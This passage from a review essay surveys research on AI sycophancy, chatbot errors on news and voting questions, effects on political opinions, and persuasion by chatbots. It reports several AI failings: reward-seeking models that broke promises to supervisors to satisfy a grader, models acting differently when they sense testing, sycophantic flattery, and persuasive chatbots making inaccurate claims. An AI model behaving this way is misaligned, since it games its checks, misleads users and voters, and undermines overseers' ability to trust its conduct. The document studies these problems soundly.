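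When a user objected and named another answer, most of the further-trained models gave up high-confidence answers nearly as often as low-confidence ones. This is close to indifference to truth as defined earlier, because the model's final claim hardly depends on how likely the model had rated it. If a resident told such an assistant that the levy was $900, the assistant might change its answer whether it had been guessing or nearly certain.

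When Yang and colleagues tested facts about mathematics and medicine, by contrast, the pre-trained versions of the models abandoned correct answers 59% to 78% of the time, and the finished models only 43% to 68%. The researchers raised objections in escalating forms, some with reasons and citations, and the models answered in free text rather than choosing a letter. Later training may help a model resist bad arguments while making it more likely to give in to an objection that offers no reasons.

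### Conservative and liberal users

Most political sycophancy tests use invented users. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) used 300 examples based on a Pew quiz about political beliefs, with 141 conservative and 159 liberal profiles. Each profile states an opinion, and the model must choose between two answers. The mix of profiles helps separate sycophancy from political bias, because a model that always chose the liberal answer would match only 53% of users. A model that behaved like Maria and David's assistant would match about 90% of each group.

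The final scores of 92% to 94% on Yang and colleagues' opinion test, which used the same family of questions, are less alarming than they look because they average politics with philosophy and language research and leave out answers that took no clear side. Summerfield and colleagues found that assistants often decline to choose a side in ordinary use. Agreeing that government should be smaller is also not a factual error. A more direct test of the worry about voters would check whether an assistant changes a political fact, such as the price of the levy, to suit the user's side.

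The user's wording strongly affects how sycophantic a model is. Across six models, *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found more sycophancy when users committed more firmly to a claim, and commands had the strongest effect. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that sycophancy also depends on whether the user asks a question or makes a statement. Residents who are surest of a false rumour may therefore be the least likely to get a correction from a model.

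Giving a model information about the user can also make it more agreeable. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user directly before the question, 14 models agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often. The profiles weren't specifically political, but an assistant with access to months of conversation could probably infer how the user votes.

### Learning what the grader wants

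Developers also train models with automated graders, such as programs that check whether code works. A model might learn to do the task, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because both kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the behavior developers intended.

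Researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research made two copies of the same model. They trained the first on thousands of invented documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who valued honesty. In the second copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders valued finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the first copy broke its promise more often, the model was following the grader's preferences rather than the leaders'.

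They applied this method to unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on. Tests of coding style, such as which quotation marks the grader or users preferred, showed a similar trend.

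Reward-seeking differs from flattering users, because a reward-seeking model would get the facts right wherever it expected a grader to check them carefully. But its honesty would depend on that expectation, and the 9% shows how good its conduct could look when honesty seemed likely to be rewarded. If it expected to be rewarded for the user's approval instead, it would tend to tell Maria and David what each wanted to hear. This last step is speculative, because Højmark and colleagues tested coding tasks and limit their claims to those.

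### What developers have changed

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would refine its training and standing instructions. It later said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would block a release over problems such as deception, even if users liked the model. Its published rules for model behaviour had already discouraged sycophancy before the update, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see a model whose goals differed so much from those OpenAI wanted. The new launch tests are more useful than another written rule, provided they resemble real conversations.

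Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), which reports tests run before release, describes the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. Its score on election integrity was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. A model can be even-handed across topics and still tell each voter what he or she wants to hear, so this result is only partial evidence about sycophancy.

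Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls the model "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. These instructions come from whoever sets up the assistant, so the tendency matters more for a campaign's chatbot than for a resident's private questions. When answering factual questions from memory, the model declined fewer than Mythos 5 did and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

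Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, which makes such scores harder to interpret. In Anthropic's behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, this awareness influenced a choice in 43% of the conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company hardly estimates how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Researchers could avoid part of the problem by comparing what an assistant tells real voters on opposite sides who ask about the same fact.

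## What everyday conversations with assistants do to political beliefs

Training for approval can make an assistant agree with its user, but tests in a simulated shop don't show what happens to a resident who asks her assistant about the levy. Nobody has told the assistant to win her over, and she probably wants something practical from it. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analysed people's political conversations with AI and found that 89.5% of users' messages were for seeking information, writing or processing documents. The answer to such a request can misinform her, teach her something or make her surer of what she already thought.

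### Nearly half of news answers had a serious fault

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, reports at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. Journalists from 22 media organisations in 18 countries judged the answers, which were in 14 languages.

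The 45% includes answers with faults other than inaccuracy. The journalists also marked answers down for missing context, for presenting opinion or satire as fact and, most often, for faulty sourcing, which affected 31% of answers. Only 20% had a major problem with accuracy, so at least 25% of all answers had a significant fault but no major inaccuracy. Some of the inaccuracies came from old information. The AI Track's *AI Assistants Misrepresent News in Nearly Half of Responses, Study Finds* reports that ChatGPT, for example, named Pope Francis as the current pope months after his death.

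An answer has a sourcing fault if it gives no source, gives a misleading one, or credits a claim to someone who never made it. Suppose an assistant correctly tells the resident that the levy is $90 a year, but credits a newspaper that never covered it. If she looks for the article, she won't find it, and may decide that the figure is wrong. If the assistant credits the same newspaper with the $900 rumour, she may stop trusting a paper that made no mistake.

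Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems 72% of the time, compared with less than 25% for each of the other three assistants. There were also signs of improvement. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the share of answers to questions about BBC news that had significant problems was 51% in an earlier BBC study and 37% in the EBU's. The companies have since released newer models, so these rates describe the assistants of 2025 better than today's.

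A test from May 2026 similarly counted different kinds of fault together. Forum AI, a company led by Meta's former head of news partnerships, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but that nearly 36% contained a factual error. More than half of the answers therefore failed without getting a fact wrong. Judges are much more likely to disagree about whether an answer is biased or poorly sourced than about whether a date is wrong. Anthropic told reporters that it would welcome a chance to review the data, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

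### Ballots and deadlines before the midterms

Questions about how and where to vote are a cleaner test because their answers are seldom a matter of opinion. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned a study of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's search summaries. By late October, the study covered 151,872 answers about 63 close races (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

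In October, 13.9% of the answers to practical questions about voting were wrong or outdated, according to a summary of NPR's coverage in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. Even a minimalist about democracy would count those errors as damage, since they can stop someone from voting.

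The Washington Post set a harder task in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026). Schaul and Duncan had six chatbots list the races and candidates for addresses in every US county, which produced more than 3,000 guides. Every voter had a House race on the ballot, but 48% of the guides didn't give the address's congressional district. Of those that did, 22% gave the wrong one, so about 41% of all the guides gave the right district.

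| Source | What the chatbots had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, on Forum AI | Answer questions about elections | Nearly 36% contained a factual error |
| The Stochastic Parrot, on IFPG | Answer voters' questions of all kinds | 5.1% had errors |
| Bot Mutiny, on IFPG | Explain how to vote | 13.9% were wrong or outdated |
| Schaul and Duncan | Name the district for an address | About 11% were wrong and 48% named none |

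The second row comes from The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage. No single error rate covers all of these tests. Error rates also varied widely between chatbots. On voting questions in IFPG's study, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of NPR's findings.

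ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors about districts in the Post's test, but mainly because they usually didn't name a district. On most of the tests developers use to compare models, they would get no credit for leaving it out. But a voter who isn't given a district and then looks it up is better off than one who is given a list of candidates she can't vote for.

Letting an assistant search the web doesn't always solve the problem. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT cited a small voter-guide site that put the county in the wrong district. The site labels much of its content as AI-generated, and its owner told the Post, "I'm just a guy with a laptop." ChatGPT's answer looks more like an error copied from its source than indifference to truth, but a voter there would still have been misinformed. Many of the other voter-guide sites behind the errors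 also seemed to be AI-generated.

A true answer can also leave out what the voter needs most. States United, an American organisation that works on elections, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to authoritative election information less than half the time. This sourcing fault is easy to fix, since every state runs an official election website.

### What agreement does to opinions

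An assistant could get its facts right and still treat voters differently depending on their politics. *AI Pandering* tested for this by having language models play voters who revealed their politics only indirectly while talking to ChatGPT or Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The assistants moved towards the voter's starting view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to voters on different sides and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

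The difference in confidence is the most worrying result, because a user's politics don't change how likely a fact is to be true. But the effect was strongest for voters with extreme views, and invented voters may make their politics more obvious than real voters do.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more certain of them, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbot and saw it as unbiased, but saw the disagreeable one as highly biased.

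Rathje and colleagues found that people enjoyed the validation, but that a one-sided presentation of facts changed their attitudes. Removing the compliments from an assistant might therefore make it less pleasant without making it any less polarising. This result applies to chatbots that the researchers had made sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that people's political attitudes didn't change when they talked to standard models.

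Agreement also affects how people judge their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users had done. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study also used a set of personal disputes in which members of an online forum had judged the user wrong, and the models took the user's side in 51% of them.

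The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either endorsed or criticised their actions. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial assistants do. People who talked to it rated themselves about one point (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or make amends.

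Participants also rated the agreeable assistant's answers as higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In another of the experiments, people read the same reply, attributed to either a person or an AI. They trusted it less when it was attributed to an AI, but its agreement affected them just as much. Labeling political answers as AI-written may therefore do little to protect voters whose assistants keep agreeing with them.

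The quarrels were between friends and relatives, so the numbers don't apply to politics. The experiments also compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more self-critical. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included a neutral assistant, which presented several perspectives without taking a side. The effect in its title would matter to deliberative democrats, since a resident who finds her neighbours tiresome after talking to an agreeable assistant may stop discussing the levy with them.

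### Agreement that brings people closer together

An experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann suggests the opposite. Each of 1,500 people faced ten decisions from a set of 30, which included dividing money with a stranger, forecasting the stock market and supporting a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some talked to a more sycophantic one and the rest used no chatbot, before everyone made a final choice.

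The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with about 62 of every 100 arguments it gave supporting the user's leaning. Yet people who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push them apart. The more sycophantic version reduced this convergence but didn't leave people significantly further apart than having no chatbot.

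Conlon and Schwardmann think this happens because people expect some flattery and allow for it. If a resident knows that her assistant tends to support her, she won't give much weight to its 62 favourable arguments, but the other 38 may include some she hadn't thought of. Frequent AI users' views converged more than occasional users' did, which fits this explanation. The explanation also implies that agreement does the most harm when it goes beyond what users are used to, as it did in the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew.

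This is good evidence against the idea that any sycophantic assistant must push people apart. It is weaker evidence about party politics, because people are less likely to have spent years defending a view on how to divide money with a stranger than a political view. The researchers found convergence in ten of the 30 tasks, divergence in one, and no clear effect in the rest.

The experiments offered people different choices, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether people want flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared an assistant that endorsed the user with one that disapproved, and Rathje and colleagues compared one that agreed with one that challenged the user. Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary sycophancy with a stronger form, which users found less useful and less enjoyable. People apparently dislike being contradicted but don't want excessive praise. A developer who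 follows users' ratings might therefore keep an assistant about as agreeable as it is now, which is less alarming than making it steadily more flattering. When the researchers sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, they found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

Even an ordinary chatbot can make people too confident. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule behind sets of numbers. The 105 people who used an unmodified GPT model became 5.4 points more confident in their guesses over three rounds. The model behaved much like a chatbot that the researchers had told to supply only confirming examples. Other people, who were shown random examples of the true rule, saw numbers that contradicted their expectations, which the sycophantic chatbots rarely supplied. A resident who asks only for reasons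 the levy is a bad idea could become too confident in the same way, even if every reason she gets is true.

### Assistants compared with search engines

Whether an assistant leaves its users worse informed depends on what they would have read otherwise, as well as on its error rate. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested this directly in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). In their survey after Britain's 2024 election, 13% of eligible voters, or about a third of chatbot users, said they had used a chatbot for political information.

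In the main experiment, 1,147 people in the UK rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person then researched two of these topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again.

After researching their topics, people in both groups believed the true statements about them more and the false ones less. The gain was 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users.

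The paper's claim that the two methods are equally effective is slightly too strong. The researchers decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible, but the plausible range for the difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots might therefore have taught people anywhere from about a third less than search did to half more. The result is still strong evidence against the fear that chatbots would leave people believing more falsehoods than before.

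In a second experiment, with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed what people learned. One likely reason is that participants were researching particular topics and could ask about specific claims, which gives an assistant less room to choose which facts to mention.

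Luettgau and colleagues note that they studied one country, four issues, short sessions and few models. They also didn't test the newest chatbots of the time, which could usually search the web. Their comparison is harder to interpret now that many search engines put an AI summary above the links.

American results are similar. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people in two nationally representative samples to use ChatGPT, Google or no help, and asked them about crime rates or vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help and about as much as Google users. Users' effort seems to matter too. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) found that learning depended more on how much people engaged with the conversation than on how the model explained things.

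Assistants that draw on vetted sources have done better still. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, which had access to California's official voter guide for the November 2024 referendums. Voters who used it answered in-depth questions better than voters who used an ordinary digital guide, and were less overconfident. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a similar assistant based on nonpartisan election data, tested on 2,474 voters in California and Texas. Compared with people who used their own preferred source, its users reported less hostility towards the other party and chose candidates who better matched their policy views. We can't infer much about ChatGPT from either result, because it may take its facts from unvetted sources.

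### Conversations compared with deliberative polls

Deliberative democrats want citizens to know more facts, but they also care about how people change their minds. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens gives its views on some policies. The participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the policies in small groups, question competing experts and give their views again.

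*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses these polls as a standard for judging an assistant's influence. An assistant does well if conversations with it tend to move average support for policies in the same directions as deliberation did. People can accept this standard without agreeing on which policies are good, as long as they agree that deliberation is a fair way to change people's minds.

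In one study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed policies from four earlier deliberative polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. The rest talked about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade anyone. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

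About 44% of people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average person's answers moved by 0.94 points on American political questions and 1.30 points on questions about chatbots. Some of this movement is probably noise, since people rarely give exactly the same answers twice, but views moved significantly more than in the travel group. Across the 65 proposals, the changes in average opinion were positively related to those in the deliberative polls, while the travel group's changes were not. The six models had very similar effects, even though users rated some much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

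Deliberation had brought people's views closer together, reducing their standard deviation by 0.13 points. After people talked to a model, the standard deviation was higher by 0.11 points on American political questions and 0.10 on questions about chatbots. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican had shrunk by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls, but it hardly changed after the conversations with models.

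The increase in spread is small, and the difference from the travel group fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07), so the experiment doesn't establish that assistants polarise people. The clearer finding is that they didn't bring people together as deliberation did. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one possible reason, since a model may be more likely than a fellow citizen with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear, but they didn't test this.

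The researchers also acknowledge limits to using deliberative polls as the standard. Somebody has to choose the briefing materials, so no poll is free of bias. The method comes from Western liberal democracies, all the participants were American, and old polls go out of date as the facts change. An assistant's effect might differ from a poll's because the assistant gave people better information. The researchers also don't want developers to train models to match the polls, because a model could produce the same average change by very different means. That last concern matters most to a deliberative democrat, since residents who each consult an assistant in private never have to answer one another's objections.

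### Better informed and further apart

Assistants can teach people true facts and still harden their opinions. Suppose Maria, who wants the levy, and David, who doesn't, each learn ten true and equally important facts from an assistant. Maria hears eight that favour the levy and two that count against it, while David hears the reverse. Both would do better in a quiz about the levy. But if both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the levy is a good idea, and each fact raises or lowers the odds by a factor of 1.2, Maria ends up at 75% and David at 25%.

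Conlon and Schwardmann measured a milder slant, with about 62 favourable arguments in every 100. With that slant, Maria would end up at 61% and David at 39%, assuming neither of them allows for it. If they did, as the people in that experiment seem to have done on average, the gap would be smaller.

The UK knowledge experiment could easily have missed this kind of change. It found no difference in extremism between chatbots and search, but it counted a change only when someone switched sides on an issue. It wouldn't have counted a resident who went from mildly to fiercely supporting the levy.

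There is stronger evidence that people learn from ordinary assistants than that their opinions harden. Two separate teams found that chatbot users learned about as much as people using a search engine. Opinions clearly hardened in experiments by Rathje and colleagues, but the researchers had made the chatbot agree with users. With ordinary assistants, the results range from people's views moving closer together to their views moving slightly further apart, a change that could be due to chance.

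But most of these experiments gave people an unfamiliar chatbot for a few minutes, while a voter's own assistant may have stored months of conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving models a profile of the user made them agree inappropriately more often, and the assistants in *AI Pandering* adapted to political views that nobody had stated outright. To find out whether such adaptation hardens opinions, researchers would need to follow voters who use their own accounts through a whole campaign, measuring what they know and how strongly they hold their views.

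## Political persuasion by language models and the accuracy of their claims

A resident's own assistant has not been told which side to take on the levy, but a campaign instructs its chatbot to persuade her to support it. The chatbot will argue for the levy whether or not the pipes need replacing, and the same model would argue against it for anyone who asked. Of the systems researchers have tested, such a chatbot comes closest to the speaker philosophers worry about, who tries to influence listeners regardless of the truth.

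The chatbot's defense of the levy is therefore no evidence that the levy is a good idea. A resident may still learn something from the chatbot's individual claims, depending on how many are accurate and whether she can tell which ones are.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest test comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political opinion twice, on a scale from 0 to 100. Between the two ratings, most of them talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for that opinion. The opinions came from a politically balanced set of 707.

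In the average set-up, people moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The points measure movement along a scale, so this doesn't mean that 9.4% of people changed sides.

Conversation was more persuasive than a written message. Reading 200 words by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and talking to the same model moved them by 3.6 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two American studies in which interactive messages had no clear advantage over a generic one, but these studies were much smaller and could more easily have missed a modest difference.

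The researchers also varied the models' instructions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, show that similar people agreed, or draw out the listener's views before arguing. The most effective instruction, to use plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic one. Moral appeals and drawing out the listener's views were less effective than the basic instruction.

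Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. "The levy is an investment in our future" contains none, while "the pipes date from 1931 and a third of them have leaked" contains two. Instructions that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and for 75% among models that AI companies had prepared for release.

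This is good evidence that facts persuade, but it doesn't show how much of the persuasion comes from the claims themselves. Although the researchers assigned the instructions at random, an instruction to use facts may also change a model's tone or the length of its replies. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the instructions was 0.77, but the plausible range was very wide, from 0.09 to 0.99.

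Tailoring the argument to the listener mattered much less. Giving models information such as the listener's initial opinion, age and party added only about 0.4 points, and Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from tailored messages either. The levy's supporters are therefore less likely to gain much by sending each household a different reason. They would probably do better to give everyone the same long list of facts, so that the town is at least discussing the same case.

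### More claims, fewer of them true

Hackenburg and colleagues used one program to extract 466,769 claims from the models' conversations and another to search the web and score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They then had two professional fact-checkers rate 198 of the messages, and the fact-checkers' accuracy scores correlated with the program's at 0.84. The program scored 81% of the claims above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

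When instructed to use facts and evidence, models made more factual claims, but a smaller share of them were accurate. Under this instruction, 62% of the claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

GPT-4o also made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. That is roughly 16 accurate and 10 inaccurate claims, compared with at most about 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate. A resident who talked to the fact-heavy version would hear about twice as many accurate claims about the levy, but more than four times as many inaccurate ones.

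The researchers then estimated how far a campaign could shift opinions by combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personal information. The estimate was 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. Chatbots with this combination made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30.0% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions.

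One part of this combination closely resembles training for approval. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. In open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. It also made a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a campaign wouldn't need one of the largest models.

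More persuasive models weren't always less accurate. Among open models that the researchers trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on examples of successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and had no detectable effect on persuasion. Developers may therefore be able to avoid much of the trade-off, although OpenAI apparently didn't with GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

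### Why the false claims look like a by-product

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether falsehoods help make these chatbots persuasive, since an invented statistic can fit an argument better than a real one. They told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to use fabricated information. It was 0.7 points less persuasive than under the ordinary instruction to use facts, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all their conditions, inaccurate claims added no persuasion beyond what the total number of claims would predict.

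However, the fabrication test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so listeners in both groups heard a similar mix of true and false claims. A model that had invented half its evidence might have been more or less persuasive.

A more likely explanation is that a model asked for 25 facts runs out of facts it can state accurately. Kalai and colleagues showed that models make more errors about facts that rarely appear in their training text, and a long argument about water pipes would soon move from national statistics to rarer facts, such as the results of a trial in one county. Nobody has tested this explanation on persuasive chatbots. If it is correct, the chatbot behaves more like the council candidate than like the landlord who lied, because it produces supporting claims as required, largely regardless of whether they are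 true.

These experiments measured only truth-tracking. To tell whether the models were also indifferent to truth, researchers would need a measure like the Bullshit Index.

### Against champion debaters

Human campaigners also stretch the truth, so it is useful to compare chatbots with the people they might replace. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 listeners. Each listener had a text conversation with a person or a model, and the researchers didn't tell them which it was.

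The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policies for the experiment, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table shows how far each group moved listeners' opinions compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

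| Persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among listeners who had opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

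Coaching didn't make the debaters detectably more persuasive. Forty-three of them returned and spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its lead when researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The models' replies had averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With the limits in place, the difference between the models and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a plausible range from −1.7 to 1.6. The models made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and listeners rated the models' arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less.

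The limit changed both the length and the timing of the messages, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But it suggests that the models won mostly by presenting more material, and that they were no better than a good debater at choosing arguments or responding to people.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade more. Each claim might persuade the listener a little more, a longer list might be more likely to include something the listener cares about, or listeners might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The data don't show which explanation is correct. The third would worry deliberative democrats most, because a listener impressed by a list's length hasn't weighed the reasons on it. The researchers add that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to think of objections.

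### Listeners who barely noticed falsehoods

In the debater experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

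After each conversation, listeners rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between this rating and the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate was only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that inaccuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in these ratings.

The measurements may understate what people noticed. A listener who spots a wrong date may see it as an honest mistake rather than a lie, and errors by the automated fact-checker would also weaken the measured correlation. The researchers didn't randomly assign true and false claims to listeners, so their evidence that the two persuade equally well is indirect. Even so, if the correlation were four times as strong, inaccuracy would still account for only 4% of the variation.

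If listeners can't detect false claims, a persuader loses very little by making them. Listeners in these conversations gave false claims about as much credit as true ones, so Frankfurt's bullshitter would rarely have been caught. According to the argument about reasoned debate, listeners will instead grow suspicious and discount everyone's claims.

The levy's opponents also can't correct false claims made in a private chat. But replacing chatbots with people wouldn't necessarily make such chats more truthful. Hackenburg and colleagues report that some models were more accurate on average than the human groups, while others were far less accurate.

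### Elections in three countries

Voters may hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about a policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on supporters of real candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The model had instructions to be respectful and factual. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

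Support for the candidate the model argued for rose by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and roughly a third of this effect remained a month later. People who had opposed that candidate moved most. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. Americans who had talked to the pro-Harris model were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump model, who were 2.2 points more likely to choose Trump. The effects were larger in Canada, at 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, at 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. The effects may have been smaller in the United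 States because nearly all Americans probably already had an opinion about Trump.

In Canada, researchers told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. The share of people intending to vote for Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points after conversations with the ordinary pro-Poilievre model, but by only 2.5 points with the version that avoided facts. The researchers found no clear difference between the two versions in intended votes for Carney or for either Polish candidate. Voting intentions don't capture small changes in opinion well, however, because most people don't switch candidates. Vargiu and Nai report that specific evidence made the chatbots more persuasive overall.

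In all three countries, models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models supporting their opponents. For the American experiment, Lin and colleagues' regression implies that opening messages scored about 88 out of 100 for accuracy when they supported Harris and 53 when they supported Trump. The gap shrank to about 9 points by the fourth message, mostly because the pro-Trump model became more accurate. Twelve other models showed similar gaps when the researchers had them write opening replies to 400 of the participants.

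Another AI model produced these scores, so its own political bias could have affected them. To test this, the researchers showed 80 of its judgements to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, with about 20 people rating each one. On average, raters agreed with each of the 80.

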